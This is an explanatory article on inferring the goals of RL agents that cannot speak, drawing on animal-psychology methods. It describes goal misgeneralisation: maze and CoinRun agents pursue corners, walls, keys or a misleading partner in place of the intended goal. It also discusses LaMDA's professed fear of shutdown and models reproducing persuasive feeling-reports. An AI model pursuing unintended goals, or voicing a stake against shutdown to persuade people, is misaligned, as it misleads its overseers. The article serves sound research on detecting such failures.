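# Inferring the Goals of AI Agents That Cannot Verbally Report Them

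## What is a goal, and how could one be found in an agent that cannot speak?

Inferring an AI agent's goals means working out from its behaviour and internal workings which outcome it is pursuing. Many agents that play video games or control robots learn by trial and error from rewards and never train on text, so nobody can ask them about their goals. Psychologists who study animals and infants have worked under the same restriction for more than a century. They offer their subjects choices, spoil a reward to see whether the subject stops working for it, block the direct path, measure surprise, and model mathematically which goal would make a movement sensible. Researchers have since applied several of these methods, or close counterparts, to artificial agents.

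Abel and Ho (2026) identify two properties of goals in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A goal controls behaviour by favouring actions that make some outcome more likely. It also combines with other goals and with knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it starts to stretch, without any change of goal. A habit lacks this flexibility and may persist when it no longer serves a purpose, while a desire may never affect behaviour. Abel and Ho do not offer the two properties as a strict definition, but an investigator can look for them. In a trained agent, the learned goal is the outcome around which the agent organises its behaviour, if there is one.

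### A network that runs mazes

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the inner workings of one of these networks. At each step, this network receives an observation, which is a 64 by 64 pixel image of the maze, the mouse and the cheese. It then outputs one of five actions: up, right, down, left or nothing. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy, and here it is a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers. When the mouse reaches the cheese, the training program records a reward of +10 and the episode ends. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 mazes.

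A single +10 at the end of a long path says little about which of the earlier moves were good ones. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), deals with this by training two parts together. The actor is the policy itself. The critic computes a value function, an estimate of how much future reward follows from a given state:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. With γ at 0.99, a square from which the mouse will reach the cheese on its 20th step has a value of about 8.3, and a square 60 steps away has a value of about 5.5. After each batch of play, the algorithm compares the results with the critic's estimates. It makes actions more probable in similar situations if they led to better results than estimated, and less probable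 if they led to worse ones. It also shifts the critic's estimates towards the results. Once training ends, the critic has no further part in choosing moves.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the agent's actions, and can use it to try out actions before taking them. PPO is "model-free", meaning that it never trains the network to predict the next image. If the maze network contains anything like a forecast, it arose as a by-product of training.

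### Why the reward is not the goal

People often use "maximising reward" as shorthand for such an agent's goal. The general claim that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal is called the "reward hypothesis", and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. The shorthand conflates two roles of reward. Writing about natural agents, de Font Reaulx uses the term "puzzle of reward" for the problem that the same quantity has to supply the signals that update a learner and also be what the learner tries to achieve.

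In the maze network, the reward used in training is visibly distinct from the goal the network learns. The reward is not part of the image, so the network never observes it. The training program uses the reward to change the network, and after training the reward has no effect. What the network ends up pursuing depends on what coincided with reward in its training mazes, where the cheese always lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then ran the trained network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could lie elsewhere and where the path to it diverged from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them. In many of the others it went past the cheese to the corner, a case of goal misgeneralisation, which means competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. Researchers still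 use the set-up; *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has a version with the cheese in the top-left corner.

The general argument comes from Alex Turner, a co-author of the maze study who writes online as TurnTrout. In a 2022 essay, Turner wrote that reward "chisels" patterns of computation into a network by strengthening whatever led to it. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around. Training selects for reaching the object and for reaching red things exactly as strongly as it selects for getting reward, so nothing in the procedure singles out reward as the agent's goal.

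Turner limited the claim to model-free methods like PPO. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* disputes it even there, objecting that a network may learn to run its own learning process inside its activations. This objection hardly applies to the maze network, which has neither memory between steps nor reward among its inputs, but it may well matter for larger agents that have both. Turner has also withdrawn part of the argument, which assumed that an agent early in training has no concept of reward for training to strengthen. He now concedes that language models have already read about reward by that stage. The agents at issue here learn from scratch in simulated worlds and have no such prior knowledge, so the original reasoning holds up better for them than for chatbots.

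The part of an agent that chooses actions (the actor) and the part that estimates future reward (the critic) can learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always against the wall at the far right. Afterwards, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside that wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so neither had learned to pursue the coin itself.

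### Three things that "it wants the cheese" can mean

The weakest reading is about prediction: supposing that the network wants the cheese lets an observer foresee what it will do better than supposing that it doesn't. Langosco and colleagues put this into mathematics, borrowing a scheme that treats every path through an environment as the product either of an "agent", which has some goal, or of a "device", which merely follows some rule:

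P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal), summed over all candidate goals

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | rule) × P(rule), summed over all candidate rules

The larger sum gives the better account. In a small grid world where every open square counted as a possible goal, the researchers calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it reliably went to where the target used to be. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started from somewhere else, scored 0.07. So the test can detect a goal even when the agent is pursuing the wrong one. It needs a list of candidate goals with a prior probability for each, and the researchers note that the sums soon become intractable in larger environments.

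A stronger reading adds the claim that something inside the network represents the cheese and steers the mouse. Predicting the mouse's path cannot establish this, since very different mechanisms can produce the same path, but intervening on the network can. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, about halfway through the network, whose activity marks where the cheese is. They then chose a spot with no cheese and set the activation for that spot in one of these channels to a high value, changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit, so the eleven channels cannot be the whole mechanism. Still, the experiment supports the claim that this network contains a representation of the cheese that steers the mouse. Behavioural tests can support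 the same claim less directly, by checking whether an agent's actions change sensibly when it learns something new about their results.

The third reading is that the network has feelings about the cheese, so that getting it is pleasant or missing it is unpleasant. The evidence so far doesn't bear on this, because a system that feels nothing could just as well follow a path that a goal predicts, or have a channel that tracks the cheese. In animals, researchers look for markers of feeling, such as tending a wound, avoiding a place associated with injury, or giving up something valuable to escape a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. Whether such trade-offs show feeling in an artificial agent is disputed, and no one has reported any marker of feeling in the maze network.

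### What silence costs and what it buys

A person can say which of two things they were after when both appeared together, what they would do in a situation that has never arisen, and why they gave up halfway. Because the maze network can't report any of this, researchers can only watch it in one maze after another. Mini and colleagues needed thousands of mazes to work out when it heads for the cheese and when it heads for the corner. But an artificial subject makes that many trials practical, since the same frozen network can run all of them without tiring or learning from the test.

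The larger gain concerns how far an agent's own reports can be trusted. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, or capable of feeling, leaked conversations in which it professed "a very deep fear of being turned off". The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discussed the case in an essay for *Aeon*, republished in full by YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto. They accept that a human's reports of hopes and fears are real evidence. But a language model has absorbed a vast body of human writing, including a great deal about which descriptions of feeling people find believable. This creates what Andrews and Birch call the gaming problem: a system without feelings can draw on human data to reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it has them. Even if the system does not intend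 to deceive anyone, its reports are then no longer evidence of feeling.

When a marker of sentience in animals is doubtful, researchers usually look for many different ones. *Testing for Sentience in AI* (Birch, 2024) explains why this fails for a system that has information about the criteria. The system might show many markers because it is sentient, or because it has learned what people find convincing and has the goal of convincing them. Birch compares this to a company that knows which signs shoppers take for eco-friendliness and fakes them.

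Andrews and Birch raise the problem about feeling, but it also applies to statements about goals. TurnTrout lists at least four readings of a language model's statement that it should do something "to get higher reward": loose talk for doing well, a phrase picked up from texts about AI, reward as a means to something else, or reward as the final aim. The lack of verbal reports therefore matters less than it first seems, at least when the reports would have come from a machine.

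Andrews and Birch point out that octopuses and crabs do not use human data to mimic what humans find persuasive, so their behaviour does not raise this worry. Neither does the behaviour of a network that learned by trial and error to turn towards the cheese in a maze, since it was not copying descriptions of hungry people. This is because of how the network was trained, not because it cannot speak. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot does not speak, but its expressions are no evidence of pain because its designers modelled them on human ones. The same worry would apply to a robot that learned from recordings of people, or that was rewarded for looking eager to a human judge.

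### Watching without reading in

That leaves behaviour, and people tend to read a lot into it. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a simple learning agent finding its way across a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and asked them to think aloud. Of the 264 statements collected, 23 were about the agent's goals, 36 about what it knew and 50 about how it made decisions. Some of the goal statements stayed close to the task ("It is trying to avoid the ice"), but others went beyond it. One observer thought the agent meant to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward contained no term for safety.

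The set-up may have invited this, since the agent appeared on screen as a little elf and one of the two questions was about what was going on "in the brain of the agent". In a follow-up with 34 people and 816 responses, Hilpert and colleagues replaced the elf with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm. People still described goals in detail, though a few denied that the robot had any. These participants had read a briefing on the robots' objectives and rewards before answering a direct question about what goals the robot had, so their answers are good evidence of how people talk about learning machines but weak evidence of what anyone could discover by watching one.

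Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, learned early to distrust such impressions. Around 1900, a horse named Hans convinced some leading experts that he could do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered correctly only when the questioner knew the answer. The horse was responding to small unconscious signals from people. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* lists head jerks and the direction people's bodies faced among these signals. Beran concludes that someone who knows the right answer should not both ask the question and score the response. People still break this rule, and in an experiment by Lit and colleagues, handlers who wrongly believed that a site held a target scent reported more alerts from their dogs there.

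A network that receives only a picture of a maze gets no cues from the experimenter's face, but like Hans, it can respond to something that reliably accompanied the right answer. For the mouse, that cue was the corner. Pfungst broke the link between cue and answer by bringing in questioners who did not know the answer, and the maze researchers did the same by moving the cheese. The scoring half of Beran's rule applies unchanged, since a researcher who picks video clips of an agent "searching" for its target can find what they hoped to find as easily as a dog handler can.

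The other early caution is Morgan's Canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set down in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by "a higher psychical faculty" when one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" would do. Morgan's dog first lifted the latch of a garden gate with its head by accident and then learned to repeat it, although the behavior looked like insight into latches. Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", though many later readers took the canon as a preference for simple explanations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a continuing dispute over what counts as simple and whether the canon helps or hinders research. The canon is easiest to defend where investigators already know that the simpler capacity is present.

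Researchers know that training a trial-and-error learner only strengthens its responses to observations. An explanation that relies on simpler processes than pursuing a goal is therefore always worth considering, and sometimes it is quick to test. For example, a mouse that merely moved up or right whenever it could would run into dead ends in most mazes. The trained network finds its way around them to the corner, so it isn't following that rule, though it could be following another of the same kind.

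## What does the agent choose when it is offered two things?

A preference test offers a subject two or more options and records which one it takes and how often. Animal welfare scientists took up the method after 1965, when a British parliamentary committee criticised the floors of hens' cages, especially those made of fine "chicken wire". One committee member, the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, suggested that scientists could "ask" animals which conditions they preferred. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) describes how two researchers tried this in 1973, using cages with a different floor in each half. The hens had no strong preferences but on the whole favoured the chicken wire.

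### Hens, cages and an outdoor run

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Marian Dawkins first gave hens free access to a battery cage and a larger pen for 12 hours and recorded how long they spent in each. The hens showed no preference. Dawkins suspected that the cage and pen were too alike, since both were indoors and differed mainly in size and in the wood shavings on the pen's floor.

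She then used a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. Turning one way led a hen to five minutes in a battery cage, and turning the other way led to five minutes in an outdoor run. Over a series of trials the hens tended to choose the run. Hens that had lived outdoors chose it consistently, while hens from battery cages tended to pick the cage at first and changed their choice after a few minutes' experience of the run. Testing each caged hen only once might therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that caged hens prefer cages.

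Free access measures how long an animal spends in each place, while a T-maze measures which place it chooses. *Assessing Animals' Preferences* (Sumpter, Foster and Temple, 2002) points out that time spent in a place is a poor guide to how much the place matters to the animal. A hen spends little of her day laying eggs, yet a nest may be very important to her. An animal that wanders at random will also spend more time in the larger space. A T-maze avoids both problems by making every choice a separate event, provided that each animal gets many trials. If each animal gets only one trial and 80 per cent choose the run, the other 20 per cent may prefer the cage, or all the animals may have the same weak preference for the run.

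### What can go wrong

Some subjects favour one side regardless of what is there. When dairy cows were offered two foods they liked about equally, they usually finished one before eating the other, and they chose which to eat first by its position. Researchers therefore swap the positions of the options. They can also measure the bias directly by making the options identical. *Light wavelength and pulsing frequency affect avoidance responses of Canada geese* first tested 23 geese in the arena with the lights on both sides switched off, and found no significant preference for either side.

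Swapping the options between sides stops a side bias from favouring one of them, but the bias still makes the animal's preference look weaker than it is. Suppose an animal always wants A but goes left out of habit on a fifth of trials. If A is on the left in half of the trials, the animal will choose it only 90 per cent of the time.

Familiarity is harder to remove because it can take a long time to wear off. Fraser and Matthews describe sows that at first strongly preferred concrete, the floor they knew, to metal and plastic. The preference weakened only after several weeks of living with all three. The order of trials can also matter, because an animal learns from each one. *Behavioural and physiological expression of arousal during decision-making in laying hens* therefore randomised the order of test conditions separately for each of its 16 hens.

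The design of the apparatus can create a preference. Sows about to give birth mostly chose the narrowest of three stalls in one experiment and the widest in another. The stalls in the first experiment had solid sides and open ends, so a narrow one hid the sow better, and she could walk straight through instead of backing out. A preference can also depend on the animal's condition. Pigs like straw for foraging, but whether they choose to lie on it depends on how warm they are.

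Even a well-controlled test shows only a relative preference. A hen that prefers the run to the cage may dislike both. The NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, warns that an animal may be choosing the option that causes it the least discomfort.

The test can, however, show which feature of an option the animal responds to. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), Dawkins found that hens preferred a large cage to a small one, and a grass floor to a wire one. When she offered them a small cage with grass and a large cage with wire, they chose the small cage.

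### From choices to scores

If a subject chooses A over B and B over C, and has a settled ordering of the three, it should also choose A over C. This property is called transitivity. Because real subjects rarely make the same choice every time, researchers often use a rule that allows for variation. The Boltzmann choice rule gives every option a score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

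P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Let A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The gap between A and B is 1, so the subject chooses A over B with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The gap between B and C is also 1, so the probability of choosing B over C is the same. The gap between A and C is 2, so the probability of choosing A over C is 0.88.

The rule requires more than transitivity. If a subject chose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, its preferences would still be transitive. But no three scores could reproduce these choices, because under the rule the first two figures imply that it would choose A over C 88 per cent of the time.

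The rule cannot represent a cycle. Suppose the subject chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The rule's best fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair instead of 73 to 27.

Animals follow such an ordering to varying degrees. Sumpter and colleagues describe an experiment in which cows pressed plates with their muzzles to get either crushed barley or one of six kinds of silage. The scores from those choices predicted which feed the cows would prefer, and how strongly, when they chose between two feeds they had never been offered together. In *Consistency, transitivity and inter-relationships between measures of choice in environmental preference tests* (2010), Browne, Caplen and colleagues had 56 hens make six T-maze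 choices between each pair of three environments, and found some evidence that the birds' choices were more transitive than chance would produce.

Mice chose less consistently. Hobbiesiefken, Urmersbach and colleagues (2023), in *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice*, fitted the same kind of score to 12 mice choosing between objects for their cages. Cycles appeared in 13.3 per cent of triplets of foraging toys, 25 per cent of triplets of shelters and 28.3 per cent of triplets of climbing structures. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triplets, because two of the eight possible results are cycles, so only the foraging toys gave much sign of an ordering. The researchers suspect that the mice valued the objects in each group about equally, so a cycle may reflect indifference.

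Scores inferred from choices between two options may also fail to predict choices among three. If the Boltzmann rule held for any number of options, adding a third option, C, would not change the ratio of A choices to B choices. In *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests* (2004), Bateson lists experiments in which this ratio did change, with honeybees, starlings, grey jays and hummingbirds. In two of the hummingbird experiments, the third option reversed the preference between the other two.

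Bateson shows how this could happen if an animal ranks the options on each quality and adds up the ranks. Suppose A has 40 units of one quality and 20 of another, while B has 20 and 40. Each comes first once and second once, so they tie. If a third option, C, is added with 30 and 10, B drops to third on the first quality while A keeps both its places. A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

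### The same test on 298 artificial agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a preference test on agents trained by trial and error. Each agent sees a picture of an 8 by 8 maze and moves up, down, left or right. It receives +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The object is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible training objects.

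Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one object each for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue here because it would have mirrored red. The 12 originals and 96 copies made up the 108 agents of the main analysis, none of which had ever seen two objects in the same maze. A wider set, which included distractors (extra objects that earn no reward), raised the total to 298 agents.

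For the test, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced each pair in 100 mazes. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Some of the difficulties of testing animals do not arise with these agents. The network is frozen, and the agents have no hunger and no memory from one step to the next, so their condition cannot change as a pig's does and the order of trials cannot affect their choices. If the researchers place the objects at random, as they did in training, a preference for one side will not favour any particular object.

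The "neither" result also helps with the problem of the least bad option, because these agents could ignore both objects, whereas a hen in a T-maze has to end up somewhere. Brown and Young treated "neither" as a competitor with a score of zero, so a negative score means that the agent usually fails to reach the object even when it doesn't go to the other one. The average score was negative. However, an agent that reaches neither object may just be stuck, so a negative score is not clear evidence of indifference.

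To test whether the choices fitted a single ordering, Brown and Young set aside a quarter of each agent's pairs, calculated scores from the rest, and used those scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each pair set aside. They repeated this for each quarter. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, excluding pairs in which the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. Training had rewarded the agents for reaching one object at a time and did not require them to rank objects they had never seen together.

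### How training history shapes the choices

Because the 24 objects include every combination of colour and shape, Brown and Young could repeat Dawkins's comparison of floor and cage size on a larger scale. They scored each feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shape usually counted for more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. One exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature, and black was the weakest.

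Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward for 3 million steps.

The order of training mattered when the two objects shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than did an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent already tended to go to red things, so it had little need to learn about the new shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. When the two objects shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

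They also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten and simulates how training would change them. An object's score is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list that marks the object's colour and shape, and w holds the ten numbers. S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features. In the simplest case, with no distractor, the simulation repeatedly adjusts w to increase

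J = p + τh(p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

The first term, p, is the probability that the agent reaches its training object. The second term rewards some randomness, since h(p) is largest when p is one half, and τ sets the weight of this term. The adjustments stop once v reaches 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from the final w of the first stage. The method predicts a choice by comparing the scores of the two objects with a score of zero for "neither".

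Persistence and blocking both follow from this set-up. Training on a red cross changes w only as much as needed for red and cross, so blue and diamond keep most of their earlier value. If red is already valuable, the red cross starts closer to the stopping point, so its shape gains less value.

The fitted numbers also show why the cross and the diamond behave differently. In a simplified calculation where every feature starts at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a score of about 0.90 and a red ring 0.35, so the shape carries over better than the colour. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond about 0.60 and a red ring 0.68, so the colour carries over slightly better.

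Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents, then measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices. Perfect predictions would have a mismatch of zero, and assuming that all three results are equally likely gives 0.368. Latent policy gradients gave 0.151. Fitting scores directly to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, the best that any Boltzmann model could do. A version that considered only the last stage of training gave 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages gave 0.153, almost as good as the full method, so order explains little of the overall variation.

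A harder test was to fit the method only to agents with one stage of training and then predict the choices of agents with two. The mismatch rose to 0.185, still about half the mismatch from guessing for those agents.

### What a stable ordering leaves open

The accuracy of 89.73 per cent is good evidence that these agents have a fairly stable ordering over the objects on offer, but it does not show what the ordering is based on. A simple program that always headed for whichever object covered more pixels would be perfectly transitive and would pass the same test without representing crosses or rings.

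Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it seemed to choose by colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. Digital images store red, green and blue in separate channels, and they concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular channel. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary, and its apparent preference for a colour was a by-product of how it found the goal.

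Brown and Young's low scores for black may have a similar cause. The maze walls are also black, so an agent cannot find a black object by its colour alone. It may ignore black as a cue because the colour doesn't help it find things, not because it has no interest in black objects. Repainting the walls would help to distinguish the two explanations.

It is also unclear whether the agents respond to whole objects or to separate features. When Brown and Young gave each agent a score for every colour and every shape and added the two, the mismatch was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object had its own score. Adding features therefore captures most of the pattern. The remaining gap suggests that some combinations are worth more or less to an agent than the sum of their parts, although a model with more than twice as many adjustable numbers would fit somewhat better anyway.

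The gap between two scores measures how reliably the agent chooses one object over the other when neither takes any effort or sacrifice to get. A large gap does not mean that the agent would work hard or give up much for its favourite.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's preference could change when they repeated the same training with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. A preference test can still describe the agent tested, but it is risky to conclude from one agent that training on a red diamond produces a preference for red. The broader patterns, such as the preference for shape and the persistence of early preferences, are safer because they are averages over many agents with different histories. But all of those agents share one kind of network and one training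 method, and Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to that kind of network.

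## How can a test separate two goals that training always rewarded together?

An agent that reliably heads for a red cross may be responding to the colour, the shape, or something else that was always there when it earned its reward. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats in the 1940s. Suppose a rat starts at the north end of a plus-shaped maze, runs to the centre and turns right into the west arm, where it finds food. It may have learned to turn right or learned where the food is, and from the north both lead to the same arm. To find out which, an experimenter can start the rat from the south. If it learned to turn right, it will go into the east arm, and if it learned where the food is, it will turn left into the west arm.

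### Turn or place

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces these experiments to a dispute between the American psychologists Clark Hull and Edward Tolman. Hull thought that animals learn links between stimuli and responses, so that reaching a junction comes to trigger a turn. Tolman thought that they learn the layout of their surroundings and use it to reach food. Tolman and colleagues gave rats two tasks in a plus maze, in both cases starting them sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite one. In one task the food stayed in the same arm, and in the other it moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that heading for a place is a simpler disposition than repeating a turn.

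That result shows which task rats find easier, but not what a rat has learned when either solution would work. Blodgett and McCutchan therefore trained rats with a single starting point and a single food arm, using a reflective disc outside the maze as the only landmark. When they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, most of the rats ignored it and made their usual turn. This seemed to favour Hull, but even a rat that followed the disc might have learned to run towards a stimulus rather than to a place. Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects and moved the rat's starting point instead, as Packard and McGaugh did in 1996.

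Packard and McGaugh ran this probe on the 8th and 16th days, and *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes how their untreated rats shifted from relying on place to relying on turns as training went on. Goodman notes that rats tend to rely on place in a room full of visible objects, and on turns in a bare room or under stress. The psychologist Frank Restle, whose review largely ended the dispute, concluded that "a rat in a maze will use all relevant cues". How much each cue matters depends on how much information it provides and on what the animal can sense. A probe's result therefore applies to the particular animal, stage of training and room tested.

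The same method works for any learner. The experimenter finds two cues that coincided throughout training and separates them, while leaving the learner able to do the task. A rat confused by the new starting point might pick an arm at random, and half the time the experimenter would wrongly class it as a place learner. Repeating the test would reveal the random choices, but a rat, unlike a frozen network, learns from every trial.

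### The coin, the corner and the keys

Langosco and colleagues present their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. After training an agent in CoinRun, they moved the coin from the right-hand end of the level to random places that the agent could reach, and the agent generally ran past it to the end. Likewise, a mouse trained with the cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner after they moved the cheese.

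The agent trained to reach a yellow line could not rely on position, because the line appeared in random places. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Unlike the corner of the maze, keys had been a real means to reward, but the agent pursued them even when they no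 longer served that purpose.

The CoinRun result needs a control, because an agent that only runs right will get some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a simple program that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score is only weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

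Langosco and colleagues used a better control, which does not compare agents of different skill. They estimated how often their agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. The agent missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin probably influenced it somewhat. "It learned to go right" is a good summary of what the agent did, but it leaves out this probable influence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a similar control in their simplified maze. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80 per cent of trials as a full preference for it.

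### Losing the skill or pursuing something else

An agent can do badly in a test because it has lost the ability to do the task or because it is competently pursuing something else, and the first kind of failure gives little evidence of its goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end of the level without the coin as goal misgeneralisation.

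*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated the obstacles skilfully but kept following the partner and losing reward, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

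Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not have. They provisionally define an agent as capable if it could learn the task there quickly compared with learning it from scratch. The condition matters for the choice between a yellow gem and a red line because an agent that cannot make out the red line will ignore it whatever its goal is.

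Running an agent for longer than it was trained for can also separate two goals, without any change to the environment. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were therefore useful. They then let it run for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters early on, which makes shields useless, but this agent kept collecting them and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix the problem.

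### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, while most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. The type of network cannot fully explain this difference, because both studies used convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters. Earlier studies had found that such networks tend to classify pictures by shape rather than colour, which may help explain Brown and Young's result.

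The agents also differed in how well they could see shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the original game's picture to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so even an agent looking for lines would often have seen only the gem. Squares in the original game's largest mazes, which are 25 squares across, are less than three pixels wide, while those in Brown and Young's mazes are all 16 pixels wide, which leaves much more room for a recognisable shape.

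The choice of colours matters too. Digital images make yellow by combining red and green, so a yellow line appears in both channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that they stayed visible, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green instead, many chose the line. Those agents may have learned to find yellow things through the green channel, where a green line looks like the yellow line from training.

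To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a green line and a red one. The agents split roughly evenly, and their choices accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. The channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it prioritised shape first and colour second.

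Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use one channel, so they do not overlap in this way. The results depend on which shapes and colours they compared. Their fitted model estimates how strongly each feature carries over to new objects: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for plus signs and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red is weaker than crosses but stronger than diamonds, which is why the agent trained on a red cross followed shape and the one trained on a red diamond followed colour. Restle's view of rats fits these agents well, since which cue they follow depends on what they can see and what stands out.

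### How often must training separate the cues?

If training sometimes separates two cues, the agent has a reason to learn which one matters. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent ran past it to the end of the level much less often. Moving the coin in more levels helped further. The maze agent was harder to correct. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right and gradually enlarged it, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

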